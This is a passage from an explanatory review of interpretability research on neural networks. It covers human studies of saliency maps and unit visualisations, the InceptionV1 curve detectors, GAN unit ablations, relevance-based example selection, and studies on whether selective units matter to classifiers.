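(Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score.)

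Grad-CAM did not help people significantly more than the map of the most conspicuous object, which a different network produced without using the classifier. The training images helped most for everyday categories, but this may have little to do with understanding the network. If the network labels a bird a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show a person what the bird should look like if the label is right.

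For dog breeds, the training images and the Extremal Perturbation maps made people less accurate. Much of the drop came from the third of test images that the researchers had altered to fool the network. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people shown the training images were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more than a simple cutoff on the network's confidence (81.1%).

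Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that overlapped better with the labelled object helped people more. The correlation between overlap and human accuracy was 0.22 at best and close to zero in most cases.

### Predicting what changes a unit's activation

Researchers have tested examples of single units in a similar way. If optimised images isolate what activates a unit, people who see them should be better than people who see top-activating photographs at predicting how covering part of an image changes the unit's activation.

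Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a square placed where it lowered the activation most and one with a square placed where it lowered the activation least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and tried to pick the copy that activated it more.

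People were right 67% of the time with either optimised images or top-activating photographs, and 60% of the time without any reference images. The references helped, but most of the success above 50% did not depend on them. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 69% with optimised images and 73% with photographs, so lack of effort by the online participants can't explain the low scores.

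Participants who saw the same references often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.33 with photographs and 0.14 with optimised images, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Optimised images in particular seem to have given people different ideas of what the unit responds to. Better ways of making these images might help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repetition of the task with 174 people, using newer optimised images for units in the output layer. In that study, the method used to make the images did affect accuracy.

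### Getting the answer by elimination

In another common task, people see the reference images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can solve this task by grouping images by meaning. In their example, the least activating images show corn, so a viewer can rule out a new image of corn and pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

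They tested how much this matters by replacing the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. These should reveal little about the unit, so people who relied on understanding it would be right about half the time. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a transformer, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both figures are significantly above 50%. The table compares them with the scores from an earlier study that had used the original task:

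| Network | Original task | Middle-ranked images | Difference | Difference as a share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 57% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the new baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 now ahead. But ResNet-50 could improve on its baseline by at most 40 points, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both networks achieved nearly the same share of their possible improvement. The control shows that their raw scores aren't comparable, but not which network has the clearer units.

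A correct answer reached by elimination is poor evidence that the viewer could name the right concept. Ruling out corn does use real information about the unit, since corn does not activate it, but it leaves almost every other concept open.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks, so that people could not answer by elimination. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three features that mattered most to a classifier trained on the model's output. For each feature, people saw an optimised image, nine of the photographs that activated it most, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active.

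In the pointing task, people clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The researchers scored the click against a heat map of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the map's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

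A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Suppose the feature is compact, so that the average exceeds the values of 80% of the pixels ($p_\mu = 0.8$). A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75, but the expected score of a random click is only $0.75 - p_\mu/2 = 0.35$. The scale therefore gives somewhat low scores for compact features.

In the other task, people described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured how well the description fitted the most active regions of the nine photographs (0.19 would be chance). Another model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants:

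| Model | Pointing | Pointing, scored with another kind of map | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

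The last four are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images, or of images with text, and serve many purposes. ViT-B, which is about the same size but was trained on labelled images, did better than all four on pointing, fit and agreement. As in the TCAV study, people's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model came last on pointing and agreement.

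ViT-B led DINOv3 by 6 points on pointing with the original heat maps, but by only 1 point with another kind of map. A person who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object might also score well, because the researchers had selected features that matter for classifying the photograph. A group that sees no examples, like the one in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, would be a better baseline than the average pixel.

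Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain the differences between models, and found that models whose features are active in compact regions scored higher (rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.99). The scoring formula cannot have produced this pattern on the pointing task, since it puts compact features at a disadvantage there. Performance on classification and two other vision tasks did not correlate significantly with any of the scores, and they conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of six models. The correlation between how well descriptions fit a model's features and how well the model divided images into labelled regions was −0.77 (p = 0.07), so more capable models may well have features that are harder to describe.

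### Does a correct prediction show that the name is right?

A person can predict a unit's activation well while being wrong about what it detects. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and cows appear in 90% of the photographs that activate it and 10% of those that don't. A viewer who believes that the unit detects cows sees one photograph of each kind and has to pick the activating one. In 81% of pairs, only the activating photograph has a cow, so the viewer is right. In another 18%, both or neither have one, so the viewer guesses and is right half the time. The viewer is therefore right 90% of the time overall. Asking the viewer to point to what activates the unit would expose this mistake, because grass and cows occupy different places, but it couldn't distinguish "cow" from "brown hide".

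The scores for descriptions are similarly limited. CLIP compares a description only with the top-activating photographs, so its score can't rule out a name that is too broad. Agreement between people doesn't solve this either, since most would presumably agree on "Monarch" for the butterfly unit from an earlier section.

People also tend to name what they consider important, even if it isn't what the examples have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people sets of images that supposedly explained why an AI had judged a scene near railway tracks to be dangerous or safe. There was no real AI, so she knew what each set had in common. In some sets, everyone was doing the same thing, such as walking, but their position relative to the tracks varied. Participants mentioned the position in 87% of their names for these sets and the action in only 37%. When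 the images shared a detail such as red clothing, 42% of the names included a detail of this kind. The focus on railway danger probably encouraged people to think about the tracks, but researchers who label units also have expectations about what a network should learn.

In a later experiment, *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people object when an AI seems to use something irrelevant. The 59 participants learned that the images would share whatever the AI had used, and that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. They then rated a simulated AI from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 55.0 when all five images repeated the original scene's background and 53.6 when the background varied. The difference was not significant, and only 5 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may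 have rated how relevant the visible features were to danger instead of asking what the AI was using. Someone who does this with a real network could overlook a sign that it uses a shortcut.

Researchers can test whether examples share something without asking anyone to name it. Paulo and Belrose had people find the one text in a group that did not activate a sparse autoencoder feature. Across 56 features, people succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They succeeded 78% of the time with texts from the highest tenths of the activation range, and did worse at low activations but still beat chance. This is good evidence that many of these features are coherent even at activations well below those of their top examples, but the odd one out can stand out for reasons that nobody could describe correctly.

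*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a feature's written description by giving people the description and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature. Three people did this for 50 features each. Because the texts are similar, people can't succeed just by recognising the general topic. For the grass unit, the equivalent would be to compare a cow on grass with a cow on a beach.

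Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people check names given to neurons against images from the whole range of activations. They tested 200 neurons from two image classifiers, with five automatically generated names per neuron. For each name, raters marked which of 90 images showed the concept. The researchers weighted these answers to estimate the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over all 50,000 images in the dataset. Averaged over the two networks, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method that generated the names.

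Some of this weakness comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 out of 10,000 images show a concept, raters with that error rate would correctly report it in about 9 images and wrongly report it in about 1,300. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the ratings with a model's estimate of whether the concept was present. A yes-or-no label also can't reach a correlation of 1 with activations that vary in strength. Still, most of the names explained little of their neurons' activity. The highest-scoring names came from the only one of the five methods that its developers had optimised to explain the full range of activations.

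## When does the correspondence hold, and does the network use the concept?

Most names that people or programs give to units explain little of the units' activity, but some names hold up under much closer examination. The best-documented case is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet. Each seems to detect curves of one orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand these neurons but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020).

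### Curve detectors

Many of the images that most activate one of these neurons, number 379, show clocks, so they fit the name "clock" as well as "curve". Cammarata therefore drew the same number of images at random from each band of activations, over 800 in total, and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. He used four groups: a curve in the neuron's orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve turned more than 45° away. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Strong activations came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values, which the network sets to zero, came from curves facing another way.

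However, the neuron is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves seem to activate it weakly or not at all. P(active | curve) may therefore be low. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to labelling errors and decided not to report the two shares. Instead, they weighted each image by its activation, since larger activations have more effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 curves with an activation of 300 and on 90 other images with an activation of 25. P(curve | active) is only 10%, but curves supply 3,000 of the 5,250 total activation, or 57%. For neuron 379, clear and imperfect curves together supplied 55% of the total activation.

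When the researchers visualised what had activated the neuron in the other 45% of images, they found that many contained faint curves the labeller had missed. But the visualisation draws the units in the previous layer that raised the neuron's activation. Many of those units detect lines and small curves, so the visualisation would tend to show curves even if the image contained none. Labels from a second person would be better evidence.

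Drawn shapes avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in the picture. Simple drawings of curves activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. The activation depended heavily on a curve's orientation and much less on its radius, colour and brightness. Sharp corners activated the neurons less than curves did, and the activation rose steadily as the researchers rounded the corners off. When they rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell as the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. However, barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

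#### Reading the weights and rebuilding the neurons

All of this evidence comes from showing the network images, and some untested kind of image might still activate the neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, add evidence from the weights. A neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations $a_j(p)$ at nearby positions $p$, with negative totals set to zero:

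$$h = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{j,\,p} w_j(p)\, a_j(p) + b\Big)$$

In the curve detectors, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and at each point they connect to units that detect a line or small curve in the matching direction. In a simplified example, a detector looks for an arch that rises, levels off and falls across three positions. Each position has a weight of +1 for a line in the matching direction and −1 for a line in any other. An arch scores 3. Two straight arms that meet in a point, with no clear line at the tip, score 2. A level line matches only in the middle and scores −1, which becomes 0.

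Olah and colleagues found no sign in the curve detectors' weights that a second kind of image would activate these neurons, though they don't understand what many smaller weights do. They also found that the curve detectors feed into units in the next layer for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

As a final test, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, using only their account of how the neurons work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-made neurons respond to drawn curves much as the originals do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence for the account, because a vague or mistaken one would not have produced a working detector. But the copy handles colours and textures less well than the original, so the account is incomplete.

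The combined evidence for calling these units "curve" detectors is very good, and it would still be very good without any one of the tests. The evidence about how the network uses them is weaker. The weights show which later units receive input from the curve detectors, but not how much the network's accuracy depends on them. To measure that, researchers would have to silence all ten detectors and see which classes the network recognizes less accurately.

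It is also hard to know how far the result extends. A program can draw thousands of curves, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a three-dimensional model of a dog. Even in the next layer of InceptionV1, one neuron looked like a curve detector with some odd secondary responses, until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A deeper neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found nothing these have in common.

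A name can also depend on details of the software. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which tested sparse autoencoder features on drawn curves, found during preparation that a PyTorch copy of the network computed one normalisation step slightly differently. This difference changed the model's behaviour significantly.

### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that generates pictures, researchers can test use more directly, because the units come before the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators that turn random numbers into realistic scenes such as churches or conference rooms. They forced a set of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and used a separate model to measure how much of the picture showed a given object. The effect of the units on object $c$ is

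$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 where the object appears and 0 elsewhere. If trees fill 30% of the picture with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25.

In conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were switched off. Tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. In bedrooms, windows were equally hard to remove, perhaps because nearly every bedroom in the training pictures has one. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door to a building, in a matching style, but did nothing in the sky or on a tree. "Door" is therefore a good name for these units only if we add that later layers can suppress their effect.

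These results show that small groups of units control particular objects. They are weaker evidence that the units' names are accurate, because the researchers used an optimisation procedure to find the 20 units with the largest effect on each object. The evidence would be stronger if someone had named the units first and then found that intervening on them had the effects the names predict.

In one of their experiments, a person looked at the ten most activating pictures for each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures contained visible flaws. Switching these off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off. The distances come from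 pictures that strongly activated the flawed units, so the improvement across all pictures would be smaller. Still, top-activating examples were enough here to predict what switching units off would do.

The top pictures can also mislead in the same kind of network. People who saw the top 20 pictures for one unit in a network that generates pictures of living rooms labeled the unit "sofa". The automatic method labeled it "ceiling" on a sample of 1,000 pictures, because many of the unit's activations beyond the top 20 fell on ceilings.

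### Choosing examples by relevance

In a classifier, the images that most activate a unit may not be the ones where the unit matters to the answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, therefore choose examples by how much a unit contributes to a class. They start from the class score and pass it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

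$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, the activations are 0.7 and 0.5 and the weights are 4 and −1. The "dog" score of 2.3 is therefore the sum of 2.8 from the first unit and −0.5 from the second, and these contributions are the units' relevance. To get a heat map for a single unit, the method sets the relevance of all the other units in its layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

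One example is a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The images that most activated the VGG-16 filters associated with the watermark suggested that these filters respond to white strokes in general, while the images in which they were most relevant showed written characters. One of the filters was also relevant to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs often carry similar watermarks, and to "puma" and "spider web", where it responded to whiskers and threads. A name based on any one of these classes would have been too narrow.

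Relevance can also distinguish units that look alike. Several filters responded to buttons in photographs of both remote controls and laptops. The filters for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys had nearly the opposite effect.

Relevance is calculated without intervening on the network, so it needs the same checks as any other saliency method. When Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark filters to zero one after another, the network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe. The images with the highest relevance are also extreme examples, so they are weak evidence of how the unit behaves on other images, and people still have to name what they show.

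In a user study, people judged whether a thick black border had influenced a classifier. Those who saw maps along with example images chosen by relevance were right 89% of the time when the border had influenced it and 73% when it hadn't. People who saw only Grad-CAM maps were right 75% and 53% of the time. People who saw only Integrated Gradients maps were close to guessing, although they were the most confident. The study had no group that saw examples chosen by activation, so we can't tell how much of the first group's advantage came from choosing examples by relevance.

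### Do selective units matter to a classifier?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, silenced units one at a time and compared the damage with how selective each unit was. Their index of selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

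A unit's selectivity is 1 if it is active on only one class and 0 if its average activity is the same for every class. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by silencing it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

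Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, however, not for features that several classes share. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A perfect eye detector, with an activation of 1 on all six and 0 on the rest, would have $\mu_{\max} = 1$ and $\mu_{-\max} = 5/9$, so its selectivity would be only 0.29. They say that their results may not carry over to features.

#### Damage to particular classes

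Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They silenced a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50%, and also lowered it on other classes, including "fountain" and "hot spring".

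The worst of 365 noisy changes will always look fairly large, so selection partly explains the size of these losses. But chance wouldn't explain why the most damaged classes match the unit's top images so well. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result. Removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but more damage to the class that suffered most.

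Two years later, Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern for groups of units in their own scene classifier. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They tested the network on telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
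|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking did not simply fit noise. The results were similar for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%. This is good evidence that the network recognises each scene mainly through a small group of units. The evidence that it uses "snow" and "mountain" is less direct, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and only then looked at their labels. Units important to many scenes also matched labelled concepts more closely, which strengthens this evidence.

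An older language model gives a clearer example of units whose names predict what goes wrong when they are silenced. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), silencing the plural unit significantly harmed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs only when the subject was plural, and silencing the singular unit harmed it only when the subject was singular. On a mixed collection of sentences, however, only silencing the plural unit had a substantial effect. Someone who tested only those sentences could have concluded that the model didn't use the singular unit.

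### Redundant units

Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, and a classifier calls a review positive if their sum is above 0.5. Silencing only one unit changes none of the classifier's answers, but silencing both makes it call every review negative.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activation distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%. But when Donnelly and Roegiest silenced the unit, the effects on performance were equivocal, according to *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). The unit's high accuracy shows that its activation contains nearly all the information needed to classify the reviews, but not which units the model relies on. The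 other 4,095 units may contain the same information, which may explain why silencing this one had equivocal effects.

Silencing groups of units is a partial remedy. In the AlexNet with the bed unit, removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The result also depends on how units are silenced. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their average did more damage than replacing them with zero, so two researchers using different methods could disagree about a unit's importance without either having made a mistake.

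#### Training without selective units

Redundancy can't explain what happens when training discourages selective units from forming at all. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only around 2%. On a larger set of photographs in more classes, reducing selectivity *raised* accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on every dataset.

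Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to other directions in the same layer, and found that it had fallen there too. The networks could still tell the classes apart, so the information must have been spread across many units.

This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need class-selective units to classify well. But researchers trained these networks to avoid such units, and an ordinary network may depend heavily on the ones it has, as the ski-resort network does. The penalty also acts on selectivity for classes, so some eye detectors like the one above could survive a moderate reduction in average selectivity, though they are unlikely to survive a reduction to near zero.

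#### Networks and units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) separates the assumption that networks learn human concepts in order to perform complex tasks from the assumption that they store these concepts in individual units. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts, along with others that people don't have, but that the evidence is against the second assumption.

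The experiments in this section mostly fit that view. Twenty units together account for nearly all of a network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but no single unit does. The curve detectors are an exception, though curves are a simple concept and it took ten neurons to cover the different orientations.

### Recent interventions in language models

Interventions can also test directions that a whole layer shares. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) looked for the parts of a language model that produce emotions such as anger in its representations. It ranked the neurons in each layer, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and measured how far the representation still pointed in the emotion's direction. The score fell sharply when two or four neurons per layer were set to zero, then changed little as the number rose to 128. Attention heads showed the same pattern.

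This suggests that a few neurons contribute much of the emotion direction, but the score is measured inside the model, so it doesn't show that the text became less angry. The levelling off is also ambiguous, because the researchers zeroed the neurons only at the last token, and attention could still bring in information about the emotion from earlier tokens.

Two interventions described earlier changed outputs as the labels predicted. One switched off sparse autoencoder features that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the other suppressed the "hunger" neuron in the sparse transformer. The first result is more convincing, partly because that experiment used random features as a control. The second experiment set the neuron's activation to a strongly negative value, which it can never take in normal use, so the model may have been reacting to an input that never occurred in training.

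By contrast, features that researchers chose by their automatic labels were poor at making the named concept appear in a model's text. Even a successful edit doesn't prove that a label is right, because autoencoders with partly random directions also did well at causal editing.

Researchers have not settled what to conclude from such mixed results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still think it important to consider carefully what researchers can infer from the presence of information in a network. An intervention is most informative when the researcher says in advance which outputs should change and which should not. For a "hunger" neuron, the researcher would check that suppressing it makes "eat" less likely after "Jack was hungry" but leaves "sleep" just as likely after "Jack was tired".
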